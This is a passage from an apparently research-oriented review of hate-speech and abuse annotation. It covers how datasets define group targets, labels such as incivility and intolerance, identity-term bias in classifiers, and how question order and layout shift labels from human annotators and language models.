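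Adding context would reduce that number. Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators conversation threads, the user's history and the platform's norms. They warn that this raises privacy concerns, tires annotators and may lower agreement, because people interpret the same background differently. Lower agreement would not necessarily mean worse labels. Three strangers who see only "You daft old goat" might wrongly agree that it is an insult. If they saw the whole conversation, two might recognise the joke while one remained suspicious.

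Wang and colleagues also suggest asking authors about their intent. A platform could prompt users to state the purpose of certain posts before they appear. Researchers could then compare annotators' guesses with the author's own statement, which they almost never have. Authors would have a reason to lie if their answers affected whether a post stayed up, and trolls would soon learn to choose "joke". The answers would be more credible in a study where they could not lead to a post's removal.

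Textual criteria don't require annotators to guess what an author intended. Annotators instead decide whether a message is directed at someone and whether it contains an insult, a threat or an aggressive command. Much of AbuseEval's decision tree uses such questions, which should be easier to answer from a single post. They are good substitutes for intent when a stranger sends a plain insult, but they fail where a separate intent question is most useful. "You daft old goat" would count as abuse because it is directed at someone and contains an insulting noun, although its author is being affectionate. The criteria would also miss the remark about reading the manual, which its author meant to sting.

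## Group-targeting: attacks on individuals, on groups, and on individuals as members of groups

Annotators can usually tell whom a message attacks without guessing its author's intent. They still need rules for which sets of people count as groups, and for attacks on one person as a member of a group.

The target affects who is harmed and how. "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse" hurts Martin but not strangers who read it. "Pensioners are a useless lot" insults every pensioner who reads it, and may also influence others, such as an employer choosing between two applicants. Martin can rebut the insult by playing well, but no pensioner can disprove a claim about millions of strangers through their own conduct. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of datasets, adds that abuse of groups often targets marginalised people and includes dehumanising language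 and incitement to violence.

Targeting a group doesn't always make a message worse. A month of daily insults could harm one person far more than a single mild joke about pensioners harms anybody. If annotators have to record severity, they therefore need a separate question for it.

### One person attacked as a member of a group

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members for belonging to it. By this definition, a slur aimed at one person, as in "You are just a [slur] to me", is hate speech. The slur insults that person by treating membership of the group as shameful, so it demeans the other members too.

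Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, use the opposite rule. They relabelled the 798 tweets that AbuseEval had classed as implicitly abusive, and under their guidelines a tweet targeting a single member of an identity group is not identity abuse. The rule stops annotators from treating every attack on a politician as an attack on the politician's party. Taken literally, it also excludes the compliment about the router and any slur aimed at one person. Such slurs may have been rare in these tweets, because they report that AbuseEval had already classed tweets with slurs as explicitly abusive.

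HateCheck's definition depends on why the author chose the victim, which the wording may not reveal. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* gives the example of female politicians, who may receive more personal abuse than their colleagues because they are women, even if no message mentions their sex. An annotator who reads "You're hopeless, resign" has no reason to record a group target. A researcher could find the pattern by comparing how much abuse male and female politicians receive, but not by having annotators read each message more carefully.

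### Parties, professions and institutions

Röttger and colleagues define protected groups by traits such as age, race, religion, sex or disability, but not by occupation. They therefore label "Artists are parasites to our society" as not hateful. Parent and colleagues count professions, political parties, political movements and the inhabitants of a city as identity groups, so their annotators would give the attack on artists the same label as an attack on immigrants. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues allow any shared characteristic to define a group target.

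Researchers who use language models to label text must make the same decision. In a prompt published in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), an attack on somebody's political affiliation does not count as an identity attack, although hostile political rhetoric can still count as toxic. That rule would suit a researcher studying discrimination, but one studying political polarisation would want a broader rule that includes political affiliation. Pooling two datasets because both have a column called "group" can therefore mix labels that follow different rules.

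Institutions and ideas raise a similar problem. Parent and colleagues exclude organisations such as the FBI and the National Football League, on the grounds that their members do not necessarily identify with them. They also separate beliefs from believers, so "Gun control is stupid" is not identity abuse, but calling its supporters stupid is. This distinction protects criticism of ideas, and annotators can apply it quickly. But it also makes the label easy to evade, since someone who wants to insult a religion's followers can call the religion filth without mentioning them.

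Five annotators with a background in linguistics applied these guidelines and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. Many of the tweets they disagreed about most were replies to messages they couldn't see. One of these tweets congratulated somebody on "Great Gun Control!" and praised her steady hand. At least one annotator found it harmless, at least one called it abuse of an identity group, and at least one called it another kind of abuse.

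### Majority groups and flattering stereotypes

HateCheck's definition protects people on grounds of sex and race, so it covers men and white people as well as women and Black people. But its tests cover only women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, so a classifier could pass every test and still miss all attacks on men.

*HateBench* (2025), a benchmark of text written by language models, includes texts about men and non-Hispanic white people. It labels 61.5% of its 239 texts about men as hate, compared with 36.2% of its 218 texts about non-binary people. The models may have produced hateful text about men more readily, so the difference is not evidence that men suffer more hate online.

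Some definitions require a vulnerable or marginalised target. The argument is that a demeaning claim does more damage when it adds to exclusion people already face. But annotators must then decide who is marginalised, which varies by place. Christians, for example, are a majority in Italy and a minority in Pakistan. Annotators can avoid this decision by recording which group a message attacks, so that each researcher can choose which groups to count.

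Flattering stereotypes are harder to record because most definitions require hostility. *HateBench* labels a sentence praising women as amazing at multitasking as not hate. That is reasonable for a hate label, but the sentence still makes a claim about all women, and some readers will take it to imply that women are suited to housework. The compliment about the router implies that women can't usually fix routers, which is more plainly demeaning. Social Bias Frames can record this difference because its annotators write down the stereotype that a post implies.

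### The Contextual Abuse Dataset

Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, gave attacks on parties and professions their own label. Their Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD) has 26,550 entries from 16 Reddit forums that seemed likely to contain abuse. Its three abusive labels differ by target:

- Identity-directed abuse is a negative statement about a social category that is fundamental to people's lives, such as religion, race, gender, nationality, disability or class.
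- Affiliation-directed abuse is negativity towards a collective that people join more or less voluntarily, such as a party, a trade union or an occupation.
- Person-directed abuse is negativity towards an identifiable person, who may be in the conversation or outside it.

An entry can have more than one of these labels. The remaining labels cover counterspeech, slurs used without hatred, and neutral text. The slur label includes reclaimed uses and comments about prejudice, so that annotators don't have to treat the word itself as an attack.

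The next table applies three sets of rules to some invented messages. The labels are the ones annotators would most likely give if they followed the definitions closely.

| Message | HateCheck's definition | Parent and colleagues | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners are a useless lot, and I hope they all read this." | Hateful | Identity abuse | Identity-directed |
| "Dentists are all crooks." | Not hateful | Identity abuse | Affiliation-directed |
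| "You're a fool, Martin, and your band is worse." | Not hateful | Non-identity abuse | Person-directed |
| "Shut up, you useless old pensioner." | Hateful | Non-identity abuse | Identity-directed and person-directed |
| "Dentistry is a waste of money." | Not hateful | Not abuse | Neutral |

Only CAD's labels distinguish the attack on dentists from both the attack on pensioners and the insult to Martin. The boundary between identity and affiliation is debatable, though. CAD treats religions as identities, but people can convert to them, and some people inherit a political party from their parents as firmly as others inherit a faith. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* says that questions about where an identity ends have no right answer.

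After four weeks of training, two annotators labelled each entry, reading every conversation from the start. They discussed all their disagreements with an expert's help until they reached a consensus. The agreement figures below measure how often annotators independently gave the same label. The F1 scores are for a BERT model trained on the labels.

| Label | Number | Share of all labels | Fleiss' kappa | BERT's F1 |
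|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-directed | 2,712 | 9.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Affiliation-directed | 1,366 | 5.0% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Person-directed | 1,112 | 4.0% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Counterspeech | 220 | 0.8% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Non-hateful slur | 149 | 0.5% | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Neutral | 21,935 | 79.8% | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The paper's text gives a lower kappa of 0.42 for identity-directed abuse, so the ranking of the three abusive labels is uncertain. The number of attacks on groups in CAD depends heavily on how a group is defined. Including parties and professions gives 4,078 attacks, about 1.5 times as many as counting only identities.

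Annotators needed earlier messages to identify roughly 25–32% of the abuse. For example, "They should all be thrown out" could refer to immigrants or referees. BERT received only the entry, and it detected 60% of the identity-directed abuse that annotators could recognise from the entry alone but only 25% of the abuse that required the conversation.

Researchers who don't need the distinctions can merge the labels later, as in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which treats all three kinds of abuse as one positive class. But researchers can't recover the three targets from a dataset that recorded only "abusive".

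### Beyond Hate: rude tone and intolerant content

In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) separated the manner of a message from its content in 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. The dataset's original labels mark each meme as hateful or not.

They define incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, or an opinion expressed with an intensity that breaks social norms. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to disqualify people. Annotators chose from three kinds of incivility and nine kinds of intolerance, which the researchers reduced to two yes-or-no labels.

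Intolerance overlaps with group-targeting but also includes attacks on the legitimacy of political opponents and threats of violence against individuals. Incivility is narrower than offensiveness because it concerns only tone, so a polite proposal to keep immigrants out of a club counts as civil.

Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled all the memes. After a discussion, they relabelled those on which the experts had disagreed, and a majority vote decided the final labels. Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but only 0.37 to 0.42 between the experts and the non-expert. Since two matching votes were enough, the final labels mostly reflect the experts' shared judgement, and a different pair of experts might label the memes differently.

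| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The two labels are strongly related, with a correlation of about 0.61 by these figures, but 19% of the memes have one without the other. Out of 1,000 memes like these, a filter that hid every uncivil meme and nothing else would hide 440, of which 310 would be intolerant and 130 merely rude. It would leave up 60 of the 370 intolerant memes, or 16%, because they are polite.

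The mistakes would probably be more lopsided on a real platform, where far fewer posts are intolerant. If 10 posts in 1,000 were intolerant and the filter hid the same share of each kind as in this collection, it would hide about eight intolerant posts and 204 tolerant ones. Tolerant posts on a platform may well be politer than those collected here, in which case the filter would hide fewer of them.

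#### Training on the old and new labels

Herrmann and colleagues tested two openly available models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tested each model without further training and after training on the same kind of label as the test, the other kind, or both. Each cell in the table gives LLaVA's accuracy first, then Qwen's.

| Training | Test: hateful | Test: uncivil | Test: intolerant |
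|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Same kind of label as the test | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Other kind of label | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Both kinds | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.81 |

GPT-5.1, a commercial model that the researchers did not train, scored 0.80 for hatefulness, 0.74 for incivility and 0.81 for intolerance. Training on the old hateful labels transferred poorly to incivility, as expected if those labels contain little information about tone.

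Herrmann and colleagues conclude that training on both kinds of label works best, but the evidence is mixed. The test set has 407 memes, so LLaVA's gains of one percentage point on the new labels amount to about four memes each. The researchers also repeated the training five times from different random starting points and averaged the accuracy on a separate validation set. In these runs, adding the old labels to the new ones did not help either model detect incivility or intolerance, and Qwen's average accuracy on intolerance fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Much of Qwen's variation came from runs that produced answers the researchers couldn't read as labels. Adding the new labels to the old ones raised average accuracy on hatefulness from 0.64 to 0.73 for LLaVA and from 0.65 to 0.68 for Qwen.

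They also compared how often each model missed harmful memes (the miss rate) with how often it flagged harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). The gap in the next table is the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a large positive gap means a model is much more likely to miss a harmful meme than to flag a harmless one.

| Model | Label | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
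| LLaVA | Hateful | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | Hateful | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | Intolerant | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

In 1,000 memes with this dataset's proportions, LLaVA would miss about 262 hateful memes and wrongly flag six or seven. With the intolerance labels, it would miss about 192 intolerant memes and wrongly flag 57. A platform might prefer the second result if it worries more about missing abuse than about silencing people.

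The two gaps come from different tasks, however. The researchers scored one version of each model against the hateful labels and the other against the intolerance labels, so some of the improvement could come from intolerance being easier to recognise. A fairer comparison would test both versions on the same labels, which the published scores allow only in part. When LLaVA was trained on the new labels and tested on the old ones, its accuracy stayed at 0.73. Its weighted F1, an average of the F1 for each class weighted by class size, rose from 0.67 to 0.71, which suggests a somewhat better balance of errors. Qwen's weighted F1 rose only from 0.74 to 0.75.

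Qwen's error rates for intolerance are also hard to reconcile with its accuracy. The error rates imply an accuracy of about 0.81, but the version trained only on the new labels scored 0.76. The rates may come from the version trained on both kinds of label, or they may leave out unreadable answers.

#### What "hateful" had meant

The old hateful label followed intolerance more closely than tone. Herrmann and colleagues tried four rules for predicting it from the new labels.

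| Rule: a meme is hateful if it is... | Matches the old label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerant | 89% | 0.76 |
| Intolerant and uncivil | 88% | 0.73 |
| Intolerant or uncivil | 81% | 0.65 |
| Uncivil | 80% | 0.59 |

Tone still seems to have made some difference. The published figures imply that about 85% of the rude intolerant memes had the old hateful label, compared with only half to two-thirds of the polite intolerant ones. The difference may be partly due to political content, which mostly didn't count towards the old label. Over 90% of the memes labelled racist, sexist or religiously intolerant had been labelled hateful, compared with 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes, the same rate as for all the memes.

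Herrmann and colleagues describe this priority as implicit, but the original definition of hatefulness lists the characteristics it covers. These include race, religion, sex and disability, but not political views. This omission is easy to forget when someone quotes a model's score for "hate".

### When naming a group counts as attacking it

A classifier can make the opposite mistake from the tone filter, treating any mention of a group as an attack on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

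They traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate holds for the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier can do well on such data by treating the word as evidence of toxicity, and training on a single toxicity label does little to make it distinguish who is attacking whom.

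To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The sentences were the same for every term, so any difference in error rates came from the terms. They added up the differences in false positives as follows:

$$D = \sum_{t \in T} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

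Here $FPR$ is the share of all harmless test sentences that the classifier flags, $FPR_t$ is the share for those containing the term $t$, and $T$ is the set of terms. If the classifier treats every term alike, $D$ is zero. $D$ is also zero for a classifier that flags every sentence, so researchers also need an overall measure of accuracy.

As a remedy, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected terms. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. $D$ fell by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones on the ordinary test set barely changed. Differences between terms remained, and the remedy requires someone to list the terms in advance.

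Commercial classifiers still had the problem in 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five moderation services on four datasets. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half toxic and half not, Google's service flagged 385. The services also missed a lot of hate that contained no obvious keywords. Perspective, a widely used service from Google's Jigsaw, missed 75% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implicit hate, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

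### Testing the distinction with HateCheck

HateCheck has 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, based partly on interviews with 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. It contrasts hateful sentences with similar-looking ones that are harmless or have a different target. Ten annotators checked the initial set of cases, reaching a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, and the researchers then removed any case without a clear answer.

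Röttger and colleagues first ran the tests on two BERT classifiers and two commercial services. They trained one BERT on Davidson and colleagues' three-class tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues' larger collection, using only the hate labels as positives. The table gives the percentage of cases each classifier got right.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, three-class data | BERT, Founta's data | Perspective |
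|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "We are a group of [identity]." | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive: "I love [identity]." | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Abuse of an individual: "You make me sick." | Not hateful | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 |
| Abuse of another group: "Artists are parasites to our society." | Not hateful | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |
| Abuse of an object: "I really can't stand cauliflower." | Not hateful | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
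| Slur: "You are just a [slur] to me." | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

HateCheck's definition of hate requires both a protected group and an attack, but the BERT trained on the three-class data usually gave the hate label to sentences with only one of the two. This is a poor result for a dataset meant to separate hate from other offensive language. SiftNinja, the other commercial service, got nearly all the harmless mentions and personal insults right, but only because it seldom flagged anything. It found 9% of the hateful cases.

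#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems do much better on these sentences, although HateCheck has been public for years and some models may have seen it during training. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, scored OpenAI's moderation service in two ways. When they counted a flag in any harm category as "hateful", the service wrongly labelled 413 of the 1,165 non-hateful cases as hateful. When they counted only flags in its hate categories, it wrongly labelled 23 and still caught all 2,563 hateful cases. Many of the extra flags may have been correct judgements of harassment or violence that counted as errors only because the test measured only hate detection.

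They then added Trump voters, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and homeless people as new targets in HateCheck's templates. The next table gives F1 scores for the services' hate categories.

| Target | OpenAI | Llama Guard 3 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 0.894 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Furries | 0.873 | 0.329 | 0.208 |
| Homeless people | 0.994 | 0.651 | 0.132 |

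Perspective's score for attacks on Trump voters is a failure only if the policy protects them. A platform whose policy leaves out political affiliation would not want those attacks flagged as hate. Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which sells an alternative that looks up a written policy before classifying each text. Users can add or remove groups by editing the policy. In their tests, it correctly stopped flagging nearly all the attacks on a group they had removed. But the groups were not fully independent, since removing homeless people from the policy also cut detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 85%.

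In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) above 0.95. All four misclassified the same 26 cases, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." The models' instructions did not include HateCheck's definition of hate, and the models apparently applied a broader one.

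Two of the models also made the reverse error with women, treating attacks on the group as personal. Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group named. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. In its explanations, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 sentence templates where Hy4 missed the version about women.

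Such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, but the labels do differ. Ordinary usage could explain part of the difference. People often say "that woman" to pick somebody out, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker could have left unmentioned. A reader might therefore find a threat against "that woman" less clearly directed at women. But usage can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which mentions no individual.

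HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected trait, but adding it to the instructions did not significantly reduce either model's gap. The definition also made Hy4 worse at recognising attacks on immigrants. It lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 attacks it had previously recognised, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

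## How the order and layout of the questions change the answers

When a dataset has separate columns for offensiveness and hate, the two judgements may not be independent, because the same annotator usually gives both answers, often within seconds of each other. Survey researchers have known for decades that an answer can depend on the wording, order and arrangement of the questions. Experiments on toxic-language annotation have found similar effects in people and in language models.

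### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' three-class collection and had people label them again. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and randomly assigned each one to one of five layouts:

- On one screen, annotators saw the tweet with options for hate speech, offensive language and neither. They could choose both of the first two.
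- In two layouts, annotators answered the two questions about each tweet on successive screens. One group always saw the hate question first, and the other always saw the offensiveness question first.
- In the last two, annotators made two passes, answering one question for all their tweets and then the other question for the same tweets. Again, one group started with hate and the other with offensiveness.

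Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The last two columns of the table give the balanced accuracy of classifiers trained on each set of labels.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate | Classifier, offensive | Classifier, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
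| Two screens, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Two passes, hate first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| Two passes, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Annotators with one screen gave the fewest hate and offensive-language labels. With two screens, the order of the questions made almost no difference to how many tweets were labelled offensive, but annotators labelled slightly fewer tweets as hate when they had just answered the offensiveness question. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for that difference, which is surprisingly large for a gap of 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 2.1, even before accounting for each annotator having labelled many tweets. The 4.6-point gap in offensive-language labels between the two-pass layouts is more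 convincing.

The researchers also compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the one-screen layout and the others, and 0.70 to 0.74 among the other four. For hate speech, it was lower, at 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement is unrelated to layout, because each layout had its own annotators, and two sets of three people would disagree about many tweets even if their screens were identical. The size of this ordinary disagreement is unknown because no two groups had the same layout.

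To test whether the differences affect classifiers, Kern and colleagues trained BERT on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on labels from all five layouts for the other 750. Balanced accuracy varied by three points for offensive language and by about two for hate. The classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so BERT does not seem to have learned a different concept from each layout.

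The one-screen layout still affected the classifier trained on its labels. For offensive language, the alpha between that classifier's predictions and the other classifiers' was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four. A platform that trained its classifier on the one-screen labels would therefore hide a noticeably different set of posts. For hate speech, the classifiers agreed with one another (0.75 to 0.84) far better than the majority labels did, probably because training on thousands of labels averages out much of the noise in individual ones.

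Classifiers for offensive language also scored worse when the test labels came from people who had judged offensiveness in their second pass rather than their first. Two research groups could therefore report different scores for the same classifier on the same tweets if their test annotators answered the questions in a different order.

### An earlier experiment with gates

Order had a larger effect in an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe the design. In the experiment, 1,007 annotators labeled 20 tweets, again from Davidson and colleagues' collection. Some chose one of three classes on a single screen, while others answered a first question that determined whether they saw a second. Each version came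 with and without a "don't know" option. Kern and colleagues report the following rates.

| Version | Hate | Offensive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, one choice | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate first; offensiveness only after "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensiveness first; hate only after "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

The 33.8% in the last row must leave out the tweets that annotators also called hateful. Annotators saw the hate question only after calling a tweet offensive, so offensive tweets can't be rarer than hateful ones. The sum of the offensive and hateful shares is therefore the share of "yes" answers to the offensiveness question, and it is about nine points lower than the same sum for the version that asked about hate first.

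In both gated versions, annotators could skip the second question by giving a particular answer to the first. When the hate question came first, a "yes" ended the task for that tweet, and annotators called more tweets hateful. When the offensiveness question came first, a "no" ended it, and they called fewer tweets offensive. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, which means giving a false answer to make a questionnaire shorter.

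The later experiment by Kern and colleagues supports this explanation. Its two-screen layouts had no gate, so no answer made the task shorter, and order changed the hate rate by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tweets. Even so, it gives reason to suspect that the gates in schemes such as OLID and Social Bias Frames, where calling a text inoffensive saves work, affect the first answer as well as hiding later ones.

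### Effort, comparison, fatigue and contrast

Annotators' attempts to save effort could also explain the low rates in Kern and colleagues' one-screen layout. The hate option was at the top of the list, so an annotator in a hurry might choose it and move on without considering the offensive option. This would reduce the offensive labels more than the hate labels, which is consistent with the results. The offensive rate was about seven points lower than in the two-screen layouts, and the hate rate was about two points lower.

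Kern and colleagues also suggest that people who see two options side by side concentrate on the difference between them. The definitions may have encouraged this. Annotators read that offensive language is highly offensive but "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which literally means that no tweet can be both. Yet they could choose both labels, and one of the examples they were given had both. More annotators may have treated the labels as alternatives when they saw the two options together.

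A sixth layout, with the single-screen options in reverse order, would have helped to separate these explanations. If annotators tend to choose the first suitable option, moving "offensive" to the top should increase the offensive rate and reduce the hate rate. If they compare the definitions, the order should matter much less. Kern and colleagues say they should have included this layout.

The two-pass layouts provide the best evidence about fatigue. Annotators labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate, the rates were 33.5% and 31.8%. Eckman, Kern and colleagues list fatigue and motivated misreporting as possible causes in their slides on the experiment, *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes another study in which annotators became slightly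 less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on.

Annotators in their second pass were also reading each tweet for the second time, and an insult may seem less offensive when reread. Fatigue also can't explain why each two-pass layout produced more hate labels than either two-screen layout. The reason may be carry-over between the questions. An annotator who alternates between them always has the milder label available for a tweet that is nasty but not quite hateful, and may become stricter about what counts as hate. In the two-pass layout that began with hate, annotators could not label any tweet as merely offensive until they had finished the first pass.

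The order of the tweets can matter as much as the order of the questions. In the experiment with 20 tweets, annotators labelled a middle group of tweets as hateful 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Beck calls this initial evidence of a contrast effect, in which people overestimate how much an item differs from the ones before it. The 18-point difference is larger than any effect of layout in either experiment, but it comes from only some of the 20 tweets.

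Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn examined three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* and found that an annotator's answer could shift toward or away from the label of the previous item. After ten attacks on pensioners, an annotator might find a compliment about a router harmless by contrast, or might give it the same label as the attacks out of habit.

### Seven language models, twelve designs

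Language models don't get bored or try to finish early, but the arrangement of the questions affects their labels too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. They varied three features of the task:

- The prompt asked about offensiveness first and then hate, or hate first and then offensiveness, or the model received the two questions in separate prompts.
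- The model received tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

These choices give 12 designs, and the researchers ran each model three times on each one. Repeating a design gave nearly the same labels, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. A model's labels varied more between designs, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.76. A researcher who checked a model only by rerunning the same prompt would overestimate how stable its labels are. The median kappa between the models' labels and the human majority was only 0.54.

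The next table shows each model's average kappas and how two design choices affected the share of tweets it labelled as hate.

| Model | Kappa, same design | Kappa, different designs | Both questions in one prompt, offensive first | Batches of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | −5.5 points | −3.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | +11.7 | +8.8 |
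| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | −1.4 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | +4.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | +7.5 | −0.8 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model when the design stayed the same, but only average when it changed. The effects also differ in direction between models, so a correction that works for one could make another worse. For offensive language, batching had the largest average effect, lowering the rate by 5.9 points. It also cuts the cost of labelling by about three-quarters, which gives researchers on a small budget a strong reason to use it.

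The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Across all combinations of model and design, the rate ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Reiter and colleagues express the added uncertainty as a design effect, which compares the total variance of an estimated rate with the variance from sampling alone:

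$$\text{deff} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{design}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here $p$ is the average rate and $n$ is the number of tweets. With 3,000 tweets, the usual 95% margin of error for the hate rate is about 1.7 points. Adding the variation between runs barely changes it. Adding the variation between designs raises it to 11.4 points, and adding the choice of model raises it to 17.7, a design effect of about 111. For offensive language the design effect is about 77. Labelling more tweets would shrink the sampling error but not the variation between runs, designs or models.

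The human labels also varied between layouts, but less than the models' labels did. The standard deviation of the offensive rate was 3.3 points across the five human layouts and 4.6 points across the six model designs without confidence scores. For the hate rate, it was 2.7 and 5.1 points. But the people and the models were given different sets of designs, and no human layout resembled batching, which had the largest average effect on the models' offensive labels. These figures therefore don't show that models are more sensitive than people to the same change.

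The share of offensive labels fell by about six points when people saw both options on one screen, but rose by about three points when the prompt asked models about offensiveness and then hate. The answer format may explain the difference, because people could choose one option and move on, while the models had to answer each question, even when the answer was "no". If so, the result supports the idea that people in the one-screen layout were saving effort.

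Reiter and colleagues warn that a model's stated confidence can't replace a comparison of designs. Asking for it raised the average offensive rate by 2.3 points, and all seven models were less confident about the same tweets when they labelled them in batches. But their figures show that confidence has some use. It differed from the rate of agreement between designs by an average of 5 to 6 points, compared with 7 to 10 points for agreement between repeated runs and 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human annotator. Low confidence also predicted fairly well which tweets' labels would change between designs, especially for GPT-5.4. Researchers could use it to choose tweets to recheck, but not to estimate how much the overall rate might change.

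### The missing test of intent

These experiments varied questions about offensiveness and hate speech, and none had a separate question about intent. Annotators may have considered the author's purpose, since the definition of hate mentions it, but their answers don't show whether they did.

An annotator's answer to one question is likely to influence their answer to the next. Workers on Social Bias Frames always judged offensiveness before intent. Someone who has just called a post offensive may want to be consistent, or may still be annoyed with its author, and either would bring the two sets of answers closer together. This could partly explain why the rates for the two labels are nearly equal. Korman and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order of their questions.

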